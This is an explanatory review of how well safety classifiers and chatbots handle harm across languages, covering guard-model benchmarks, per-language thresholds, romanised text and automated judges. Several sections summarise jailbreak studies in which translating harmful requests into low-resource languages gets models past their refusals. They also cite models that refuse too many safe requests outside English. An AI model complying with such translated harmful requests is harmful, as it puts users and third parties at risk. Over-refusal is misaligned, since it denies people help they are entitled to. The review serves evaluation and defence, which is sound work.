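| Model | All in English | English rules, African-language conversation | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
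| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Almost every model did worse in the African languages. NeMoGuard, a guard model built for English, had the steepest fall, from 36.9 to 1.4. A score that low means it caught only about 1% of the violations.

But F1 scores don't show which kind of error increased. About half of the conversations probably break the rules, so a classifier that flagged everything would score about 67, which is what CultureGuard scored when everything was in an African language. Abdullahi and colleagues found that CultureGuard and PolyGuard both missed a larger share of violations in English than in the African languages, so CultureGuard's score must have fallen because it flagged more acceptable conversations. A company that counted CultureGuard's flags without human checks would be more likely to overcount violations in these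 languages than to undercount them.

The gpt-oss-safeguard models are open models from OpenAI that label text under a policy the user supplies. The larger one lost about 14 points when only the conversations were in African languages, and another 30 when the policy was also in those languages. About two-thirds of the decline therefore came from translating the policy, which a company could avoid by keeping it in English.

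The models did much worse in some languages than in others. When everything was in an African language, selected models misjudged an average of 24% of the Swahili conversations and 44% of the Nyanja ones, though the test had only 39 Nyanja conversations.

Bad translations may account for part of the decline. The team used an automated quality score to remove the worst ones. Four native speakers, who each read 20 examples in one language, helped set the cut-off. The team then applied the same cut-off to the other six languages, for which it had no native speakers.

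### Harder harmless examples

A classifier can look equally good in every language if the harmless texts in the test are too easy. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, showed this using probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity instead of its answers. They trained the probes only on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine other languages.

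In the easy version of the test, the probes had to tell harmful requests from ordinary instructions. In the hard version, the harmless prompts used wording that resembled harmful requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. These are the results for the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Language | AUC, easy version | AUC, hard version |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
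| Arabic | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

A second model, Aya Expanse, gave similar results. Poor translation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English, the Telugu ones matched the originals about as closely as the Arabic and Vietnamese ones did, yet the drop in Telugu was five to ten times larger.

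The choice of examples affects what a company should do about the problem. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) concluded from easy examples that chat models still recognise harm in low-resource languages and mainly need a different threshold there. If so, a company could fix much of the problem just by changing the threshold. But no threshold can separate harmful texts from harmless ones if the classifier ranks them almost at random, as the Amharic probe did in the hard version.

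The experiment tested probes inside two chat models, not guard models. The two versions also used different harmful prompts, so the harmless prompts may not explain the whole drop. The paper's description of its method is also confusing, because it refers to the harmful prompts in the hard version as safe requests.

### Thin and translated training data

Developers have few labelled examples of harm in most languages, so they often translate English ones. According to Sabadin's paper, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard both rely heavily on translated data. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard model meant for 100 languages, although its developers translated their training data into only 13 well-resourced ones. They grouped the 100 languages by similarity and chose one or two from each group, expecting the rest to benefit.

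Translating English training data is much cheaper than collecting examples in every language, but a classifier can learn from the translations only the harms that were in the English data. The English data probably won't include the South-East Asian insult "banana", for example.

Translation can also fail in ways that are hard to notice. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes a guard model trained on translations into 46 languages. The AI models used for translation refused to translate some of the harmful prompts, typically 5% to 20% in each language and more in low-resource ones. One refusal in Swahili went into the data as if it were a harmless prompt.

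Astroware also had a model check whether the translations had kept their harmful intent. In a trial, this model rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that a manual review found accurate. The company therefore turned off the check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, which left fewer safeguards in languages that already had little data.

More training data in the target language seems to help. For *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on about 7,000 prompts in Bangla, which has roughly 250 million speakers. It missed at most 1% of unsafe prompts in their test, while three existing guard models missed between 30% and 57% of the same prompts in Bangla script. The comparison favors the new classifier because its training prompts came from the same sources as the test. The test was also easier because most of the harmless prompts were customer-support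 requests based on product reviews, which are easy to distinguish from requests for help with a crime.

### One threshold for every language

A classifier can give higher scores in one language than in another even when the texts are equally harmful. In Sabadin's test, the toxicity classifier's typical score for a harmless text was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 in both languages, it missed 54% of the hate in French and 25% in Portuguese, and flagged 42% of the harmless texts in French and 58% in Portuguese. Across the eleven languages, it tended to miss less hate in those where it flagged more harmless texts.

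A separate threshold for each language is a good remedy if the classifier ranks texts correctly but its scores are too low or too high. It would do little for this toxicity classifier, whose AUC was 0.53 in French. Lowering the French threshold would catch more hateful text, but it would add false positives almost as quickly.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested a shared threshold on a different task, working out what a user wants from a short command. The researchers used 1,000 US English commands to choose a threshold at which 95% of the answers a model accepted should be correct, then applied it to 51 other combinations of language and region. One model stayed above 95% only where the change of language reduced its accuracy by less than about one percentage point, which was about the margin above 95% that the threshold had left in English.

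The study concludes that anyone using a classifier in several languages needs a labelled sample in each. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) also recommends checking each language separately. It found that thresholds tested only in English gave speakers of lower-resource languages much less reliable decisions, with no warning.

### Romanised and mixed-language text

The same request can also get a different label depending on how the user writes it. Kabir and colleagues took 1,351 unsafe Bangla prompts and made three versions of each: one in Bangla script, one in Latin letters, and one with about 40% of the words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu ones.

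| Guard model | Missed in Bangla script | Missed in mixed language | Missed in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |

Mixing languages made only a small difference, but writing Bangla in Latin letters nearly doubled PolyGuard's miss rate and more than doubled that of IndicGuard, a classifier built for Indian languages. Llama Guard 3's miss rate fell slightly with Latin letters. Software produced the romanised and mixed versions, so they may not match how people write. The test also has no English version, so it can't show whether the models do worse in Bangla than in English.

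Even so, a company could easily misjudge a classifier's recall by testing it in only one script. PolyGuard's recall on these prompts is 67% in Bangla script but 40% in Latin letters.

Training data often leaves out this kind of writing. Astroware told its translation models to write Hindi in Devanagari, its usual script, and never in Latin letters. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the guard model only partly covers attacks that mix languages. Keyword lists are even more sensitive to script. The list in Sabadin's study had its Hindi words in Devanagari, so it caught none of the romanised hate.

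### Treating a script as a sign of harm

A classifier can also make the opposite mistake and flag harmless text because of its script. Astroware at first translated only harmful prompts, so most of its guard model's training text in other scripts was harmful. The model learned to treat those scripts as a sign of harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

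The company then translated a harmless counterpart along with each harmful prompt, but this only partly solved the problem. The smaller version of the model still flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in the report's Indic group and 62.7% in its South-East Asian group. These figures probably cover only Hindi and Thai, because the report's overall averages match its group results if the test was PolyGuardPrompts, a 17-language test set in which Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai the only South-East Asian one.

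The report compares these results with English figures from other tests, in which the model flagged 4.3% of safe prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. On that basis, it concludes that the model flags too much in every other language group but misses less harm than in English. The English results from the same test lead to a different conclusion:

| Language group | Safe prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
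|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| South-East Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |

The model flags safe prompts in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic about as often as in English, so a non-Latin script alone no longer seems to cause false flags. But the model misses more harmful content in every other language group than in English.

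Astroware blames the Indic and South-East Asian results partly on a shortage of harmful examples in the training data. But harmful prompts made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, so a shortage can't be the full explanation. The results don't cover the seven African languages in the training data.

A company that counted this model's flags in Hindi without checking them would probably report far too much harm. If fluent reviewers removed the false positives, the company would undercount slightly, but the reviewers would have to read a huge number of harmless prompts.

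### What OpenAI discloses about its classifiers

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced that a new version had improved in 39 of 40 languages. The improvement was 42% overall and 70% for low-resource languages such as Khmer and Swati.

OpenAI compared the models using AUPRC, which measures how well a model catches harmful text without flagging harmless text across all possible thresholds. The biggest improvement was in Telugu, where the new model was 6.4 times better. If that means its AUPRC was 6.4 times higher, the old model scored at most about 0.16, because the maximum is 1. Researchers used OpenAI's earlier moderation tool to measure toxicity in WildChat, so their results for languages like Telugu are probably unreliable.

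The announcement shows that the new model was an improvement, but not how much harmful Telugu text it still misses at the threshold a company would use. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) doesn't give this figure either. It lists an AUPRC for each type of harm, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, but no error rates by language, and mentions only that accuracy improved across forty languages. The evaluations date from September 2024.

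OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the gpt-oss-safeguard models includes results in 14 languages from a test of general knowledge. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model answered 85% of questions correctly in Spanish, 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba. OpenAI cautions that these results don't directly measure how well the models classify content.

*UbuntuGuard* supports that caution. The larger model knew more than the smaller one in both Swahili and Yoruba but was much worse at judging conversations when everything was in an African language.

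The same report describes how OpenAI labels its own traffic. The company's stronger internal model, Safety Reasoner, is too slow to run on everything, so smaller classifiers select the text it checks. The share of harmful text it finds therefore depends on how much they pass on. If the small classifiers passed on 40% of the harmful Yoruba text and Safety Reasoner recognised 90% of that, the company would find only 36% of the harmful text, even though testing Safety Reasoner alone would give a recall of 90%. OpenAI doesn't report either figure by language.

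### From test scores to live traffic

A company can't simply use the recall from one of these tests to correct its own estimate, because recall depends on how common each kind of harm is. Qwen3Guard 8B's recall for implicit hate is 91% in English and 37% in Arabic. Suppose it catches 90% of all other harmful text in every language. If implicit hate made up a fifth of the harmful text on a platform, overall recall would be about 90% in English and 79% in Arabic. If implicit hate made up half, overall recall would be about 91% in English and 63% in Arabic.

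Many of the tests also don't measure how well a classifier detects harmful chatbot replies, which a company needs to know to estimate how often its chatbot produces them. Sabadin's study used hateful statements, the guard models in the Bangla test classified only users' prompts, and HaloGuard can't screen replies. *UbuntuGuard* does test replies, but AI models wrote them and software translated them. Chatbots probably use more standard spelling than their users do, so classifiers may miss less harmful content in replies than in users' messages.

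Tests that avoid translation can still have doubtful labels. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, used local AI regulations to build a test in 13 language settings, most of them well-resourced. AI models wrote the test's requests and replies directly in the target language and decided which were harmful, but people agreed with the labels only 81.6% of the time on average. If some labels are wrong, a classifier's measured recall will be wrong too.

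False positive rates are even harder to apply to live traffic. Researchers choose harmless texts that look harmful, and these are a small part of what people normally write. PolyGuard flagged 61% of such texts in English, but it would flag a far smaller share of ordinary conversations. A test with 1,000 harmless texts is also too small to measure false positives for rare harms. As in Pinterest's calculation, a false positive rate of 0.1% can nearly double the measured prevalence, but a classifier with that rate would flag only about one of the 1,000 texts.

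None of the tests covers the private classifiers that the largest AI companies run on their own chatbots. Those classifiers may be much better than the open ones, or have different weaknesses.

The tests can still help a company decide which languages to check first in its own classifier. They give good reason not to assume that recall measured in English holds in Arabic, romanised Hindi or Amharic. Sabadin and co-authors advise platforms not to conclude that nothing harmful happened just because a system flagged nothing in a language it barely supports.

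## Experiments on whether models produce more harm outside English

A classifier that misses most harmful text in Yoruba barely distorts an estimate if the chatbot rarely writes harmful text in Yoruba. The worked example with three groups of languages assumed that conversations in low-resource languages were three times as likely to be harmful as English ones. To test whether real models produce more harm in such languages, researchers send a model the same harmful requests in several languages and report either the attack success rate (the share of requests that get a harmful answer) or the refusal rate (the share the model declines).

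The first tests found large gaps. Newer ones disagree, partly because the models differ and partly because researchers count nonsensical answers in different ways.

### The first tests

The most quoted figure comes from Yong, Menghini and Bach's *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023). They used software to translate harmful English requests into other languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the replies back. GPT-4 complied with under 1% of the requests in English and 79% in low-resource languages. In languages with more text available, the rate for each language stayed below 15%, according to *Large Language Model Translation Safety*, a summary from Slator, a translation industry news site.

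The 79% figure counts a request as successful if GPT-4 complied in at least one of four low-resource languages, so it applies to an attacker who can try one language after another. The rates for single languages ranged from 16% in Guarani to 53% in Zulu, and these are the relevant rates for someone who writes in only one of those languages.

In 2023, Deng, Zhang and colleagues published *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. They had native speakers translate 315 English requests into nine languages to create a test set called MultiJail. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content when the requests were in low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) as when they were in well-resourced ones, even without any added instruction to misbehave.

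Deng and colleagues chose requests likely to draw out harmful answers, so the test doesn't show what happens when people ask ordinary questions. Writers often describe the result as harm without hostile intent, but this is true only in the narrow sense that the users in this scenario weren't trying to trick the model.

Shen and colleagues also found in *The Language Barrier* (2024) that GPT-4 gave a relevant answer to almost all requests in well-resourced languages but to only 80% in low-resource ones. A model can therefore be less likely to refuse a harmful request in a low-resource language, which raises the attack success rate, but also less able to answer it, which lowers the rate.

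### Refusals in three small open models

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open models from 2024, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sorted 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The six low-resource languages, each making up less than 0.1% of the collection, were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Each model received 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests per language, and an automated judge decided whether it had refused.

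| Model | Harmful requests refused, ten well-resourced languages | Harmful requests refused, six low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% |

The average for the seven languages in between, such as Arabic and Hindi, was 78.9%, so most of the decline occurred in the languages with the least text. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages. People who checked 600 of the judge's decisions agreed with 92.5% of them. The judge mislabeled non-refusals as refusals more often than the reverse, so the true refusal rates are probably a little lower.

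The researchers wanted to know whether harmful requests in these languages leave no trace of their harmfulness inside the model, or leave one that doesn't trigger a refusal. A model's internal activity as it reads a request is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers separately over harmful and harmless requests in the ten well-resourced languages. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gave them a direction that points from harmless towards harmful. A request's harmfulness score is how far its activity lies along that direction.

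The scores separated harmful from harmless requests well, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages. But harmful requests tended to score lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so fewer reached the range in which the models refuse. Using one classifier threshold for every language causes much the same problem.

To check that refusals depend on the score, the researchers changed it. Removing the direction from the models' activity cut refusals in well-resourced languages to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models. Adding more of the direction in low-resource languages brought back many refusals, though these languages needed a larger increase.

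Setting a separate threshold for each language also helped. The researchers adjusted the models using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language. The refusal rate was then 54.5 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, compared with about 34 points without the adjustment.

Low scores probably aren't the only cause, since some requests got no refusal even after the push. The harmless requests were also easy to tell from the harmful ones. In Balani and Panda's experiment, a similar score was almost useless for telling them apart in Amharic once the harmless prompts used harmful-sounding words.

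### Answers that make no sense

Four other studies also tested Llama 3.1 8B, which makes it possible to compare their methods:

- *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) measured refusals of 200 unsafe requests in English and 11 other languages.
- *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) counted unsafe answers to 75 requests in English and five other languages.
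- *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared attack success rates in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin.
- Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, had a model score how well each answer handled the risk in a request, in English and ten African languages.

| Study | Measure | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Harmful requests refused | 83.5% (average of English and nine other well-resourced languages) | 32.5% in six low-resource languages |
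| *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* | Unsafe requests refused | 97.5% | 80.6% in Bengali, 69.5% in Turkish |
| *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* | Unsafe answers | 0 of 75 | 35 of 375 in five languages |
| Azime and colleagues | Handling of risk, out of 100 | 76.0 | 32.2 in ten African languages |
| *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* | Attack success rate | Baseline | 23 points lower in Yoruba |

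In four of the studies the model is less safe outside English, but in the last it looks much safer in Yoruba, which the researchers attribute to poor comprehension. Another model, Aya 101, had an attack success rate 35 points lower in Yoruba than in English, but its comprehension score in Yoruba was only 0.28 out of 1. GPT-4o mini's attack success rate was higher in Yoruba (41%) than in English (18%), while Gemini 2.0 Flash's was almost the same in all three languages.

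Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in English, refuses 80 and gives harmful answers to 20. In a low-resource language, it refuses 30, gives harmful answers to 15 and writes nonsense in reply to the other 55. The model looks safer in the low-resource language if researchers measure its attack success rate, which drops from 20% to 15%, but far less safe if they measure its refusal rate, which drops from 80% to 30%. If they counted only the responses that made sense, 15 of 45 would be harmful, or 33%.

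Both effects could apply to Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the drop in refusals that Aziz and colleagues measured may come from useless answers rather than harmful ones.

Azime and colleagues use the term "incidental non-assistance" for cases where a model fails to help with a harmful request only because its answer is garbled, incomplete or irrelevant. They found many such answers in African languages. A test that checks only whether the user got help would count these answers as safe.

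For their test, an AI model wrote scenarios set in particular African countries, along with safe and unsafe requests for each. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labelled the requests and corrected the machine translations. A GPT-5.6 model then scored the answers of ten models for both safety and language. These are the scores, out of 100, for five of them:

| Model | Handling of risk, African languages | Handling of risk, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
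|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

All ten models handled risk worse in the African languages, but the gap was 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 44 points for Llama. The judge came from the same company as the top-scoring model and may have favoured it. The pattern is still plausible because the models that wrote worst in African languages also tended to handle risk worst.

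This also affects a company that tracks the attack success rate in one language over time. In the example above, suppose a new version of the model wrote fluently, and the 55 nonsensical answers became refusals and harmful answers in the same proportions as the rest. The attack success rate would rise from 15% to 33%, although the model's tendency to comply with harmful requests rather than refuse them had not changed.

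Azime and colleagues also trained two small models on examples of good answers and refusals in African languages. Proper refusals replaced many of the garbled answers, so improving a model's language skills need not make it produce more harm if the training also covers safety.

A model can also keep refusing unsafe requests outside English by refusing too many requests overall. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, a Qwen model refused unsafe requests about equally often in all languages tested. But it refused 6.4% of safe requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages, which made it less helpful to users outside English.

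### Counting only requests that were safe in English

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. It defines the bypass rate as the share of requests a model answered safely in English that it answered unsafely in another language. The average bypass rate ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%, depending on the model.

The condition is useful because some requests get unsafe answers in every language. Counting them would raise the rate in Khmer or Igbo without showing that translation made any difference. Excluding them leaves the requests for which the change of language may have mattered.

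But the bypass rate can't show that a model is less safe in English. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 300 of 1,000 requests in English and 150 in Telugu, and 100 requests get unsafe answers in both. The bypass rate covers only the 700 requests the model answered safely in English. Of those, 50 got unsafe answers in Telugu, so the bypass rate is about 7%. The model gives twice as many unsafe answers in English, but the rate excludes the 200 requests that got unsafe answers only in English.

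A bypass rate above zero doesn't prove there is a gap between English and other languages, because models often give different answers to the same request. If a model answered a quarter of requests unsafely at random in every language, including English, its bypass rate would be 25%. This problem is smaller for models that are safer in English, because fewer requests are excluded for getting an unsafe English answer. For a model that is almost always safe in English, a bypass rate of 21.9% would be strong evidence of a gap.

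Migone found that the risk was concentrated in certain language families and that most models shared this pattern. Broken translations could explain part of the pattern, since translation software also does worst in particular families. However, some models followed the pattern more strongly than others, and these differences remained after every check for translation errors. A ranking of the models by safety was much less reliable. Nine of the ten models changed rank across three ways of applying the English condition, although all three were meant to estimate the same quantity and used the same answers.

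Welo Data, a company that tests AI models, published a white paper with the same main title and runs a public leaderboard of nine models in 51 languages. The company reports that every model became less safe outside English. But it chose the leaderboard's 50 requests to maximise the gap between English and low-resource languages, and it prioritised low-resource languages with the largest gaps. The results therefore show how models handle some of the worst cases, but not how large the gap usually is.

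### Models that are less safe in English

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that many commercial models had the opposite problem. The Stanford University team tested models from five families on the MultiJail requests, now in ten languages including English. They ran most models at several settings that control how varied the answers are, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each of the 3,150 prompts ten times, for about 1.9 million answers.

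A raw attack success rate combines failures with different causes. A model may give an unsafe answer in Swahili because it is poorly trained, because the request is one that almost every model answers, because Swahili is hard for all models, or because the translation is bad. The team separated these causes with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. They treated each configuration as a pupil, each request as a question, and a safe answer as a correct one.

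They modelled the chance of a safe answer as

*P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])*

where *σ* is a function that turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The other symbols are:

- *θ*: how safe the configuration is in English
- *δ*: how much safer or less safe it is in the other language
- *β*: how hard the request is to answer safely in English
- *γ*: how much harder the other language makes requests in general
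- *τ*: how much harder this particular request is in that language than *β* and *γ* predict
- *α*: how sharply the request separates safer configurations from less safe ones

A hypothetical configuration with *θ* = 2 has a *σ*(1.5), or 82%, chance of giving a safe answer to an English request with *β* = 0.5 and *α* = 1. If Swahili makes all requests harder by 0.5, the chance falls to 73%. If the Swahili translation of this request is also misleading and adds another 1.5, the chance falls to 38%.

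The team can tell these effects apart because every configuration answers the same requests. If nearly all of them do unexpectedly badly on one request in Swahili, the cause is probably the request or its translation. If they all do somewhat worse on Swahili requests in general, the cause is the language. If only one configuration does worse in Swahili, the likely cause is its own safety training. To keep the estimates from trading off against each other, the team used 40 requests that gave similar results in every language as fixed points, and assumed that *τ* was close to zero unless the data showed otherwise.

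In 22 of the 61 configurations, the rate of unsafe answers was highest in English:

| Model family | Unsafe answers, range across configurations | Configurations that were worst in English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | None |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | None |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |

xAI's Grok models showed by far the clearest reversal, giving unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For the versions that don't reason before answering, the figures were 35.4% and 18.8%. GPT and Claude models tended to be less safe outside English, consistent with earlier research.

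Grok seems to have understood the requests in Bengali, since only 2.2% of its answers showed incomprehension. After a correction for this, English was still 6 to 9 percentage points worse than each low-resource language. In the 300 pairs of requests and answers that researchers read from the configurations with a reversal, the English answers gave detailed help and the low-resource ones were short refusals. Garbled answers may explain why weak models look safe in Yoruba, but they don't explain Grok's results.

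An automated judge that missed harmful answers in low-resource languages could also produce a false reversal. The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with people on 93% to 97% of a sample of 300 answers. Native speakers checked only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers, and the team checked the rest, including Swahili and Javanese, using Google Translate. The check therefore supports the Bengali result better than the Swahili and Javanese results, but with only 30 answers per language it could easily miss a modest error.

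The 61 configurations come from only 16 models, so the 22 that were worst in English aren't independent of one another, and the reversal comes mostly from Grok. On a second set of requests, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were again worst in English, but eight of the Grok configurations had left the group and eight GPT configurations had joined it. Zhang, Patel and colleagues take this as evidence that the reversal isn't limited to Grok. It also suggests that whether a model is worse in English can depend on which requests and languages researchers choose.

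Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, although a few severe mistranslations caused some of the largest values. When models received the same request ten times, their answers were less consistent in low-resource languages. Most tests ask each question only once, so their results will be noisiest in these languages, which are the ones researchers most want to learn about.

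In other recent tests, the effect of language also depended on the model. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) in multi-turn conversations. Gemini 3 Flash complied with harmful requests more readily in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, while Qwen3-Next complied less readily in Hindi and Telugu than in English. Sometimes the agents tried to help but used their tools so badly that the task failed, and the researchers didn't count these as successful attacks.

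*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), which used human translators, found that translation alone no longer reliably gets past the safeguards of current models. But *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint test by several governments, found generally weaker protection against jailbreaks outside English.

These results are compatible. Aziz and colleagues tested three small open models that refused an average of 44% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, whereas most of the commercial models in the Stanford study gave unsafe answers to under 12% of requests overall. A company that builds on a small open model should expect a large safety gap between English and other languages, but one with a leading commercial model can't assume a gap in either direction without testing.

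### Translated requests and local ones

Most of these tests translate English requests, and the results may change when researchers write requests to suit the language. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested both approaches on open models. Translated requests succeeded 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals on Gemma, Olmo and two versions of Apertus. Adapting another set of requests to the local culture raised the attack success rate against the smaller Apertus model in all eight languages shown, but lowered it in most of them against three other models. A company that tested only translations could therefore overestimate the danger from its users in some languages and underestimate it in others.

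Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, wrote requests directly in four West African languages and tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on them. The model refused about 90% of requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers. The order roughly follows how much text each language has online.

These differences are hard to interpret because the English requests were blunt, while those in other languages used local framings such as folklore, historical drama or the voice of a traditional ruler. Faruna argues that language mattered more than framing, but the published figures don't include results for the same framed requests in English, which the model might also have complied with.

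An even bigger problem is the scoring. Faruna's program recognised refusals by looking for English phrases such as "I can't", and also counted very short answers as likely refusals. Faruna acknowledges that the program would have recorded a Hausa refusal from Gemini as compliance unless it was very short. That would exaggerate the gap. Faruna also tested only 14 requests per language, so the difference between Yoruba and Igala is about three requests.

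The paper also miscalculates its main measure, drift, which it defines as the proportion of English refusals that disappear in the other language, or 1 − (refusal rate in the language ÷ refusal rate in English). For Igala that is 1 − 35/90, or 0.61, but the paper gives 0.55, which is 90% minus 35%. The other three drift figures have the same error. The study documents four cases in which Gemini gave harmful help in a West African language after refusing the paired English request, which shows that such failures happen, but it doesn't provide a sound estimate of how often.

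### The languages that tests leave out

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and concludes that models remain less safe in low-resource languages. Several of the most striking results it cites are from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are years old. It also finds fewer safety tests for African languages than for those of other multilingual regions.

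Even widely used tests cover few languages. Deng and colleagues' study and the Stanford study are both based on MultiJail, which does not include Uzbek, Kazakh or Burmese, the three languages whose share of ChatGPT users grew fastest. Aziz and colleagues included Burmese, and Welo Data's leaderboard includes Kazakh.

Companies could test far more languages than outside researchers can afford to, but few of the system reports that Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed describe such tests. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can become less effective in low-resource languages and in prompts that mix languages.

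### Why an attack success rate is not a prevalence

An attack success rate describes what happens after someone sends a harmful request. Prevalence also depends on how often people send them, and on how often the model produces harm when nobody asked for it. If *q* is the share of conversations with a harmful request, *a* is the attack success rate and *b* is the share of other conversations in which the model produces something harmful anyway, then

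*prevalence = q × a + (1 − q) × b*

Suppose 0.4% of English conversations contain a harmful request and the model complies with 5% of them. In a low-resource language, 0.1% of conversations contain one, and the model complies with 20%. If *b* is zero, the prevalence is 0.02% in both languages. The model is four times as likely to comply with a harmful request in the low-resource language, but people using that language see harmful answers no more often than English speakers do.

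None of these experiments measures *q*, which could be higher or lower in a low-resource language than in English and needn't reflect what most of that language's speakers want. If people learn that a model complies more readily in Zulu, some who don't speak Zulu may translate their requests into it. In a language with little traffic, a few such people could account for most of the harmful conversations.

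The value of *a* in real use may also differ from the test result. Researchers pick requests that are clearly harmful and often difficult to handle, and Welo Data picked those with the largest gaps. Real users make different requests, word them differently, and may keep trying after a refusal.

The experiments also mostly omit *b*, although it can matter more than the rest of the formula. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which the open model gpt-oss-20B, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. Asking whether a product is safe isn't a harmful request, so a test of refusals wouldn't include the question. If *b* were 0.05% in the example above, conversations without a harmful request would produce about two and a half times as much harm as those with one.

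A company could estimate *q* from its own logs, but it would probably use a classifier to find the harmful requests. If the classifier caught 90% of them in English and 30% in the low-resource language, and reviewers removed the false positives, the company would estimate *q* at 0.36% in English and 0.03% in the other language. Multiplying these estimates by the correct attack success rates would give a prevalence of 0.018% in English and 0.006% in the low-resource language, although the true prevalence is 0.02% in both.

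## Automated judges compared with native speakers

Researchers who test chatbots in many languages usually have an automated judge decide which answers are harmful. If the judge misses more harm in Telugu than in English, the measured attack success rate in Telugu will be too low, and so will any prevalence estimate that relies on the same judge. Researchers can check this by having native speakers label the same answers.

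### The international joint test

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (January 2026) compared an automated judge with human evaluators in ten languages. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the test, with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK.

The full set had 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaking attempts, 148 prompts about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The teams translated over 6,000 prompts from English, using software and human translators, and gave them to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Annotators then answered the same two questions, and their answers took precedence over the judge's.

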